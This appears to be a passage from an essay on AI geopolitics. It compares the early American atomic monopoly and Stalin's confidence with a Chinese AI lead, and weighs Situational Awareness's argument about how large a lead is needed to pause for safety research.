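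If the bomb did influence Stalin, it did so long before the Soviet Union had an arsenal. A single successful test may have made him bolder than his tiny stock of plutonium justified. By contrast, the American monopoly gave the United States less usable power than the Americans supposed. In January 1946 US military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 atomic bombs, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, but by the end of that year the country had only about seven. The planners did not know this, because the figure was secret. A Chinese company that briefly had the world's best model might make its government more confident, as the test may have done for Stalin, even if the company could run only a few copies.

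A few months also matter to supporters of a pause because companies could use them for safety work. Situational Awareness argues that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making very advanced AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. It gives the example of a country using a comfortable lead to take an extra six months for safety research. If American companies did this with a rival eight months behind, they would still be ahead, but by only two months, which Situational Awareness considers too little. They would have to make enough progress on safety during the pause to justify the closer race afterward.
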